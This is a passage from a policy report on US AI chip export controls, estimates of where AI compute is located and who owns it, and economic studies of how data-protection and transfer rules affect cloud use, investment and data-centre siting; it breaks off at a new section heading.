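A Malaysian company that wanted to buy 5,000 H100s and rent most of them to a Chinese AI developer would need a licence simply because it is in Malaysia, one of five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. An American company building a data centre in Malaysia is exempt from this requirement if its supplier reports the sale to BIS.

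Both companies, however, need a licence to serve the Chinese developer. This second requirement applies in every country when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, and its owner or operator may then have to apply for a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

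Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions" and could lose access to new chips, which matters most to operators that plan to expand. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and operators can point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing.

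Commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system. It could also be a weakness in the rule, because a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender system to training a language model, and the company renting them out may not be able to tell.

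The rule applies when chips leave the United States, or when they change hands or are put to a new use abroad. It does not treat renting itself as an export, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to be outside it. If BIS leaves this unchanged, the rule could move some Chinese training to the United States.

The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show that a chip is not controlled when its designer is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. A Malaysian company could therefore find it harder to have its own AI chip made in Taiwan.

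The Diffusion Rule would have required Microsoft to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. Its replacement, the November rule, has no such quota. It favours American ownership wherever the data centre is, and does much less to keep data centres in the United States.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or around 95 servers with eight chips each. For B200s, the limit is about 333 chips. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than 100 times that number. The 300 servers that the engineers with the hard drives reportedly used would also have exceeded the limit if each held eight H100s.

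A company could not train a frontier model with only 758 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The company could use them to train a small model, adapt an existing one or run one to answer users' questions. BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which may be why it set the limit so low.

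The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as one system. An operator therefore could not stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among three connected buildings, though it might be able to if the buildings were unconnected. It is also unclear whether the chips of several small Chinese customers in one building count together. Morrison Foerster expects companies to address the limit and how chips are added up in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

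BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion. They could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

### Why weights are hard to control after release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people copy the file, post it on other sites and sometimes modify it. Deleting the original doesn't remove those copies, and no government has authority over everyone who holds one. A licence requirement can therefore work only before publication. After that, governments can still restrict the computing power needed to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which would fill the memory of 13 H100s. Chip controls make H100s harder to buy, but a Chinese company could rent enough of them to hold 58 copies of the model and stay under the new limit.

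Closed weights are easier to control because the developer also wants to keep them secret. They have had no export category of their own since November, but sending them to certain military or weapons programmes can still require a licence. The government can also act against a single company, as it did in June 2026 with its order on Anthropic's models. Neither control prevents distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a closed model's answers.

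The government's regulations generally do not cover published information, so it would have to change them before requiring a licence for open weights. It has made exceptions to cover some encryption software and files used to print guns, but has shown little interest in doing the same for AI. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another agency in the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. BIS cited the report when it exempted open-weight models from the Diffusion Rule.

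A licence requirement would also raise a free-speech problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before publication. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges accepted that source code can be expression. Opponents of licensing argue that the same is true of weights, which researchers publish so that others can study and improve them. They add that an official could suppress a model by taking too long to decide.

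The usual reply is that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of model weights for that purpose, so the government would be regulating what the weights do. Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) provides some precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but held that the order targeted its function.

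A ban on publishing model weights would restrict some scientific communication, because researchers examine weights to find out how models work. A rule that applied to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be hard to defend in court, because the size of a training run is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. A court would be more likely to uphold a narrower rule that covered only models that had given real help with biological weapons in tests, and that included a short deadline and quick access to a judge.

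### Chip bills in Congress

BIS can rewrite its own rules, as the history of the Diffusion Rule shows, so some members of Congress want to put chip controls into law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. That authority would answer the objection that renting is not an export, and could extend the controls to data centres in the United States. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect.

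Other bills target sales to China that the administration might approve. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but the final law left it out. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms sales.

In early December 2026 lawmakers were again considering adding stricter chip controls to the defence bill. Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse. The November rule may have made legislation seem less urgent. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

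## Counts of where models are trained and who owns the computers

No government publishes a list of where companies train AI models, and few developers disclose where they train theirs. Researchers therefore count things that leave public traces, such as large groups of chips, shipments recorded by customs and buildings visible in satellite images. Many of the counts come from the research institute Epoch AI, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

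### Known clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The researchers found systems through web searches, company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. They looked up each system's chips, owner and location.

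In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the dataset (850,000 H100-equivalents) and China about 15% (110,000). The European Union hosted another 50,000. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from less than 40% in 2019, when governments and universities ran most of the big machines.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their sample covers 10 to 20% of the capacity that met their definition, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. They also have little data on Google, which rarely reveals where it installs the chips it designs for itself. One newly discovered system could noticeably change the distribution, but the researchers trust the country shares because they checked them against other data.

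Clusters are hardest to count in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. A cluster's location also doesn't show who uses it, since companies rent out many of these systems through the cloud.

### Chips by owner and by destination

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns AI chips without locating the buildings that hold them. It estimates how many chips the main designers have sold and divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from such companies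 and other cloud providers.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the number and sales of resellers inside China, and the results largely overlapped. It estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world total at 17.1 million. Adding the median estimate would raise China's share to about 9%, and adding the highest would raise it to about 14%, still without counting rented chips.

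More recently, researchers have counted AI chips by tracking them through customs. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, joining processors to memory, so researchers can trace shipments from there and add the chips China makes for itself. By this method, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ho Ying-chen (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia, that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

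Ho also puts China's share of AI chips by number at about 18%. If both figures for China cover the same chips, the average AI chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. US controls would produce that pattern because they restrict chips by performance. So would a growing reliance on weaker Chinese chips, which is partly a response to the controls.

Customs counts are unreliable when goods move on from the first country they reach. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports to China. A count based only on the Malaysian records would place about US$3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

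### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Chinese operators disclose little, so Epoch AI studied one of the country's largest AI sites, the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, from above (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, owns the chips there.

The researchers bought high-resolution satellite images and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can use. The researchers excluded one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI servers. In the rest they found four complete buildings, with room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They looked for signs that each building was running, such as vapour above a cooling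 tower or a coloured blur where a fan was turning, and concluded that three were.

They could not see the chips, so they assumed that Huawei had equipped each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, and had filled about 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

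Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. The share may be lower, at 5.5%, because Epoch AI's directory of data centres lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of the confidence interval for Horinger would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Horinger's three running buildings have about 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), while Colossus 2 has 1,246. Horinger thus has almost 14% of Colossus 2's power but 5.5% of its compute, so SpaceX gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. With its present chips, Huawei would need around 3,100 megawatts to match Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

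The 7% figure compares two individual sites. By the customs count, China has about a seventh of the American total. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China's chips are probably spread over many smaller sites. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI's database held just over 60 of the world's largest AI data centres in July 2026, three of them in China. The database covered only about 27% of the world's AI compute.

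### Models and cloud regions

Stanford's AI Index also counts "notable" models, which researchers select for advancing the state of the art, being widely cited or having historical importance. The 2025 edition lists 40 from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The index assigns each model to the country where its developer is based, so a model that ByteDance trained in Malaysia would count as Chinese.

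The American lead in notable models is less than three to one, much smaller than the lead in chips. One reason is that a notable model doesn't have to be large. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an American model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and similar results on several tests. Counts of models are therefore a poor guide to where the big training runs happen.

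Counts of data centres can mislead in the other direction. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small server hall and Colossus 2 each count as one.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute instead checked where the large cloud companies offer AI chips for rent. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) separates countries whose cloud regions have chips suited to training from countries that only have chips better suited to running models. Most countries had neither. In the researchers' 2025 data, only about 32 countries had any AI cloud regions. American companies operated 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The method works for China because Chinese cloud companies advertise their services too. But the catalogues don't list how many chips a region has, and they leave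 out companies such as SpaceX that build clusters for themselves.

### Before and after October 2022

In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States already had about 70% of the world's known AI compute at the start of 2019, almost four years before it began to control chip exports.

| Date | What researchers counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | Known clusters, by location | About 70% | About 20% |
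| Start of 2022 | Known clusters, by location | Not stated | About 40%, possibly an error |
| March 2025 | Known clusters, by location | About 75% | About 15% |
| End of 2025 | Chips, by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| 2022 to 2026 | Chips, by destination | 72% | About 10% |

China's share doubled in the three years before the controls and then fell by more than half. This is the best evidence in the counts that the controls mattered, but it depends on the early 2022 figure, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether that peak was real or came from gaps in their data. The sample is so small that a single decision about what to count can matter a great deal. For example, the dataset includes the Chinese system Sunway OceanLight, which has more than 100,000 processors, although the researchers were unsure whether to count them as AI chips.

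The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the controls reduced China's share. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first rule, and American technology companies then began buying chips on a scale that no one else matched. The share of world compute owned by the five largest of these companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They also gained on European and smaller American companies, which the controls did not restrict. China's share would probably have fallen after 2022 even if Nvidia had been free to sell there, though perhaps not as far.

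The American share also doesn't closely follow changes in the rules. It was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022, although BIS had relaxed its policy on chips such as the H200 in January. That change may have come too late to affect those months, since Nvidia was still only preparing to export H200s to China in April.

Researchers can use these counts to establish levels, trends and, less reliably, ownership. To measure the effect of the controls, they would also need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which customs offices don't record.

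### The Gulf and South-East Asia

In March 2025 every country other than the United States and China shared about 10% of the known capacity, and the European Union had a good part of that. The Gulf's role was still mostly in the future. In mid-2025 the planned projects that Epoch AI listed included these:

| Project | Planned size | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| AI campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | Emirati company G42 builds it and operates it with American companies |
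| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | 1,000 MW | OpenAI |
| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW | DataVolt |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW | Humain, part public and part private, with Nvidia chips |

Epoch AI gave completion years between 2029 and 2031 and marked those for Stargate UAE and Neom as guesses. Projects of this size seldom finish on time.

The US and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for Stargate UAE is 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly eight times what the rule would have let one approved company install in a middle-group country by 2027. An American company with worldwide authorisation could instead have placed up to 7% of its AI computing there, which might have exceeded that limit for the largest companies. Even so, the rule would have made a campus on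 this scale much harder to plan. The Gulf supports the view that border rules affect where companies build better than the US–China totals do.

Data centres in South-East Asia expanded earlier and have different owners. The think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, described Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Epoch AI's current list of 99 large AI data centres includes two in Johor, Malaysia. DayOne, a Singapore company that gets most of its revenue from one customer, runs both.

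Other owners are harder to identify. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that did business with Alibaba, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with imports of US$4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. These chips would count as Malaysian or Singaporean if sorted by location, but many would count as Chinese if sorted by user. The foreign partners in the Gulf are mainly American.

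### Electricity and money

China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about two and a half times as much as the United States. If electricity decided where companies build AI, China should be much further ahead than it is. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes how China's continuing construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

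Data-centre capacity is a closer measure, and SemiAnalysis has counted it building by building. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate the power capacity of all data centres, including those that don't run AI, at the end of 2026:

| Region | Data-centre capacity |
|---|---|
| United States | 56 GW |
| China | Over 24 GW |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | About 15 GW |
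| Europe, Middle East and Africa | About 14 GW |
| Latin America | About 2 GW |

The Chinese figure is based on more than 1,000 facilities and is better supported than most, since earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15. The United States has a little over twice China's data-centre power but about seven times its AI compute. China has the buildings and the electricity but lacks good chips, as at Horinger.

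Electricity explains where companies build within a country better than chip rules do. Of Epoch AI's 99 sites, 15 are in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and many of the newer ones are close to major power and fibre lines. US chip rules are the same in every state, so they can't explain why a company prefers Texas to Oregon. Power may also matter more in future when companies choose between countries. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and they expect power to be the main limit on growth.

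Investment fits the American lead better. In 2025, private investment in AI was US$285.9 billion in the United States and US$12.4 billion in China, according to the website *US vs China*, which credits Stanford's AI Index. In 2024 the figures were US$109.1 billion and US$9.3 billion, with US$4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These sums leave out government money, which is important in China, and what large companies spend on their own data centres. The gap in company spending is also wide. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected about US$200 billion of capital spending that year across its whole business. In 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about US$53 billion) over three years.

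Pilz and colleagues attribute the American position to the country's dominance in cloud computing and AI development, both of which came before the controls. But the controls may have caused part of the gap in investment, because a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips has less to spend its money on, and investors may hesitate to fund a developer that could lose its supply of chips.

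## Statistical studies of data rules

Economists have studied the GDPR more than any other data rule, partly because it suits their methods. It took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018, while most US firms carried on as before. Researchers can therefore measure how much European firms changed after that date and subtract how much similar US firms changed over the same period. This gives a good estimate of the law's effect if the two groups were following the same trend beforehand and nothing else made them diverge afterwards.

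No published study has statistically estimated how data rules affect where frontier models are trained, and there are too few frontier developers for such a comparison. The existing studies cover ordinary firms' use of the cloud, investment in start-ups, phone apps, patents, trade and new data centres, so they bear on frontier AI only indirectly.

### Cloud use after the GDPR

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from one of the largest cloud providers. It compares about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, controlling for industry and earlier cloud use. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect. In the law's second year, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American trend implied. Slower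 growth would produce the same gap, so the European firms may not have deleted any data.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 22%. Data is a small part of most firms' expenses, so total production costs rose by only 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing. The cost of data rose less for large firms and for firms that do a lot of computing. Frontier developers fit both descriptions, but they use data in ways that few firms in the sample did.

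Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reject the 22% estimate and doubt that the GDPR caused the gap. The estimate depends on the law making storage more expensive relative to computing, but the GDPR regulates all processing of personal data, including computing. They also find it implausible that manufacturers fell behind by 40% in storage and software firms by only 25%, since manufacturers are unlikely to use more personal data than software firms. They suspect the AI boom instead, because American AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, which could have made American cloud use grow faster without any privacy law.

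Demirer and colleagues found little sign that European firms had switched to other cloud providers or faced higher prices. Those checks can't rule out that an American boom beginning in the same year contributed to the gap. The researchers suggest that manufacturers, with less sophisticated data systems, may have complied by keeping less data. That is possible, but how much of the gap the GDPR caused remains uncertain.

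### Start-ups, apps and patents

The GDPR could also affect AI by discouraging investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals for European start-ups with deals for those in the United States and the rest of the world. INFORMS reports in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* that the data came from two funding databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert. After May 2018, European start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others, especially if they were new, worked with data or sold to consumers. Martin and von Grafenstein, summarising this and related studies, put the relative fall at 22% to 25% in the monthly number of deals and up to 34% in average deal size.

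Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared industries more and less exposed to data rules. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. From 2014 to 2019, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19% in the more exposed European industries relative to the less exposed ones. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or fund a company alone, so European founders may have lost advice and contacts as well as money.

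These falls are large, but the gap in AI funding is much larger. The highest estimates are a quarter fewer deals, each a third smaller. If they applied to AI companies in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, the law would have roughly halved their funding. Without it, Britain's private AI investment in 2024 would have been about US$9 billion instead of US$4.5 billion, compared with US$109.1 billion in the United States. The loss could build up over the years, because companies that were never founded can't attract later investors, but the GDPR can still explain only a small part of the American lead.

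The best-known study of apps is much less reliable. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of them to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Critics object that the study has no comparison group and that Google was removing low-quality apps at the time. Apple's App Store had no similar rise in exits, although the GDPR applied there too.

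*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorts AI patents from 57 countries into methods that need a lot of data, such as deep learning, and methods that need less. After the GDPR, firms with more exposure to EU markets shifted towards methods that need less data, and most of the shift came from EU firms. The effect was small. Martin and von Grafenstein report a 1.5% fall in data-intensive patents, a 1.6% rise in the others and a 1.1% fall in EU firms' AI patents overall. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT. Frontier developers also now keep many of their methods secret, so patents are a poor measure of their work.

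German firms report bigger problems than the patents would suggest. In a 2024 survey by Bitkom, the digital industry's association, 52% of firms said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. In a survey of information-economy firms by the economic research institute ZEW, the share was 24%, up from 13% in 2020. Managers may blame the law for projects that would have failed anyway, and Bitkom's members would benefit from looser rules. Neither survey shows that any firm moved its computing abroad.

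Data rules may affect which companies can build AI more than which countries they build it in. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet studied makers of voice assistants under California's privacy law, which restricts trade in personal data. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, companies with large stores of their own data gained an advantage over those that had to buy it, with happier customers and better financial results. The GDPR could have the same effect in Europe, where the companies with the most users are mostly American.

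### The GDPR's transfer rules on their own

These studies measure the GDPR as a whole, including its rules on consent, security, deletion and fines. Only Chapter V restricts sending data abroad, and the EU's earlier privacy directive already let personal data go freely only to countries with adequate protection. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* that the GDPR changed the conditions for such transfers only marginally. Comparing the years before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018 therefore captures little of the effect of transfer rules.

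The cloud study captures even less of the effect of cross-border controls. Demirer and colleagues left out every firm that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, because the GDPR covered only some of those firms' data. The remaining European firms already kept their data in Europe. Their cloud use probably slowed because of the cost of handling personal data there, which moving the servers would not have reduced.

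Adequacy decisions allow a cleaner test, because each one removes the paperwork for data transfers to a country while leaving the rest of the law unchanged. Ferracane and colleagues examined the 14 decisions the EU adopted between 2000 and 2020. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, distance and other ties, and found that after a decision, digital trade between the EU and the approved country rose by 7% to 9% compared with other trade.

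Approved countries also traded more with one another, but only if the United States was among them. The Commission chooses its partners partly for political reasons, so it may favour countries whose trade with Europe was about to grow anyway. But before the decisions, trade with approved countries had not grown faster than trade with other countries.

*International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in South America. After they were approved, Argentina exported about 28% more digital services to other approved countries and Uruguay about 11% more. The effect can take five years or more to develop fully.

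The European result suggests that transfer rules are a modest burden on trade with countries that lack an adequacy decision. A company that wants to train a model in Texas on European customers' data faces the same kind of burden, if it has the right to use the data. Avoiding some contracts and legal advice would hardly justify building a second training cluster in Europe.

### Do transfer laws attract data centres?

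By 2024, 172 countries and territories had laws that restricted or complicated sending personal data abroad. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tested whether such laws lead companies to build data centres in the countries that adopt them. They used a language model to grade each country's law from 0, for no restriction, to 6, for official approval of every transfer, and checked many of the grades by hand. They then compared the number of new data centres built each year from 2010 to 2024 in 63 countries that had adopted a law at least as strict as the GDPR with the number in countries that had not yet done so.

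| Countries | Extra data centres a year after a stricter law | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Larger economies | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| Smaller economies | −0.16 | 0.17 |

The estimated increase in data centre openings across all countries is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In larger economies the increase is statistically significant, at about 40% of the number they were opening before. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also calculate that the countries with strict laws would have had about 15% fewer data centres without them, but that figure depends on the uncertain result for all countries. Stricter laws had no effect on data centres for cryptocurrency mining, which uses no personal data, so a general building boom is a less likely explanation for the increase.

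The study puts the EU in the same group as China, whose rules are much stricter, so it can't show whether a strict localisation law has a larger effect than the GDPR. It also counts buildings rather than computing power.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain how a law could reduce computing overall and still increase it at home. In their model, firms must do a minimum share of their computing in the country, written ω. If foreign computing is cheaper, the average price a firm pays is:

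foreign price + ω × (domestic price − foreign price)

Suppose foreign computing costs 1.00 a unit and domestic computing 1.20, and a new law raises the share of computing that must be domestic from 20% to 40%. The average price goes from 1.04 to 1.08. If firms cut their use by about 2% for each 1% rise in price, total computing falls by 7%, but domestic computing rises by 85%. If domestic computing were much more expensive, the fall in total use could cancel the domestic gain.

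In the model, firms can buy what they need at home. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that this may not be true of the specialised chips used for advanced training. They therefore think a country can gain data centres for regulated data and still depend as much as before on foreign computing for frontier AI.

### Storing data, running models and training them

A company can comply with a localisation law by putting a database in the country. Running a model there takes more equipment, but the company can install it in small clusters near its users, which also gives them faster answers. Training a frontier model, however, takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and a developer does it once for all its markets. One country's user data is usually a small part of what the developer needs for training, and leaving it out costs less than moving the chips.

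Companies have mostly behaved this way in Europe, where several released their AI products late.

| Product | First release | EU release | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | None given publicly |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts |
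| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024, to all paying users | October 2024 | Extra outside review in some places |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition law |

Privacy rules delayed at least two of these products, but Apple blamed a competition law for its delay, so late launches don't reliably measure the effect of data rules. The delays affected only where people could use the products. When Meta AI launched in the EU, Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on data from its EU users. Meta responded to the data dispute by leaving out that data, and it did not move its chips.

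In July 2024, Meta also said it would not release in the EU its upcoming models that handle both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for the Llama 3.2 image models, released that September, excluded people and companies based there. This restriction did not bring training to Europe either.

Some companies now offer to store and process customers' data in Europe. In February 2025 OpenAI began offering European storage to organisations that use ChatGPT and European processing of requests to developers who build on its models. It did not offer to train its models there. Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary" the same month, which lets business customers keep and process most of their data in the region. The GDPR didn't require either service, since contracts would usually have been enough to make transfers lawful. Customers such as banks and public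 bodies wanted local hosting, partly to avoid legal doubts about transfers.

China is the main exception. Its data rules reportedly keep Alibaba's and ByteDance's further training on Chinese users' data in the country, though this stage is smaller and comes later than the training they do abroad.

The evidence from company choices is limited. Developers announce launches and hosting options because customers care about them, but they rarely explain why they chose a site for a training cluster. A developer could have rejected a European site partly because of privacy law without telling anyone. Privacy law would have to be a minor reason, though, because a company can easily train in one country and sell in another.

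### Trust and local capacity

Supporters of data rules say that such studies count the costs of the rules but not the benefits. Demirer and colleagues accept that their figures exclude the value of privacy, which is hard to measure. Supporters also expect people to use digital services more if they trust them. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, a joint study by the World Trade Organization and the OECD, which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, gives this argument some support. Its simulations suggest that global GDP would rise by 1.77% if every country let data flow freely subject to safeguards. If countries dropped their rules on data flows, GDP would fall by nearly 1%, because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings. According to the WTO, the worst outcome is full fragmentation, which would cut GDP by 4.5%. These projections support privacy safeguards more than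 localisation.

Surveys suggest that storing data locally adds little trust. Prince and Wallsten (2025), in *Do people around the world care where their data are stored?*, asked people in seven countries to choose between options for several kinds of data, such as health and financial records. People placed only a modest extra value on keeping their data in their own country. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one quantitative study of whether the GDPR increased trust, and it showed no increase. In two interview studies, people said they liked having their data stored in Europe, but they may not choose their apps on that basis.

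The argument about local capacity has more support. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, defends governments' freedom to require local storage, partly for the sake of competition in AI, and objects to trade agreements that remove this freedom. *International regulatory cooperation and services trade* reports that working towards an adequacy decision in Argentina and Uruguay also helped to develop data protection standards in the wider region. However, the data-centre study found no gain in smaller economies, which include most of the countries the South Centre represents.

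Privacy law can also force firms to organise their data. Cao and Kretschmer (2025) studied 11 large American financial companies and found that those with more European business invested more in AI five years after the GDPR took effect. To comply, the companies had to catalogue and standardise their data, which they also needed to do for AI. Eleven rich companies are a very small sample, and all of them could still train and use AI under looser American rules. The GDPR also created much of the demand for privacy software, but American companies dominate that new market, so Europe has gained less from it.

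Kässi and Lehdonvirta offer a different justification, which doesn't depend on growth. A government may accept higher costs as insurance against a foreign state reading its citizens' data or cutting off a service. Local data centres can provide some of that insurance for hospital records or bank accounts, but less for AI if the chips, cloud company and model are all American.

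## What happened after chip exports to China were restricted

The American chip controls resemble a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for one group and not for others, because Chinese developers did not choose to lose access and the first rule has a clear date, October 2022. However, the controls fell mainly on China, and no similar country kept its access, so economists cannot make the kind of comparison they could make between firms inside and outside the GDPR.

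The restrictions were weak at first. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits, and its sales to China and Hong Kong nearly tripled, from US$5.8 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to US$17.1 billion two years later. Other customers increased their orders even faster, so China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13%. Direct sales almost stopped in 2025, after the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. The controls have slowed the growth of Chinese computing but have not stopped it.

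### What Chinese developers say about chips

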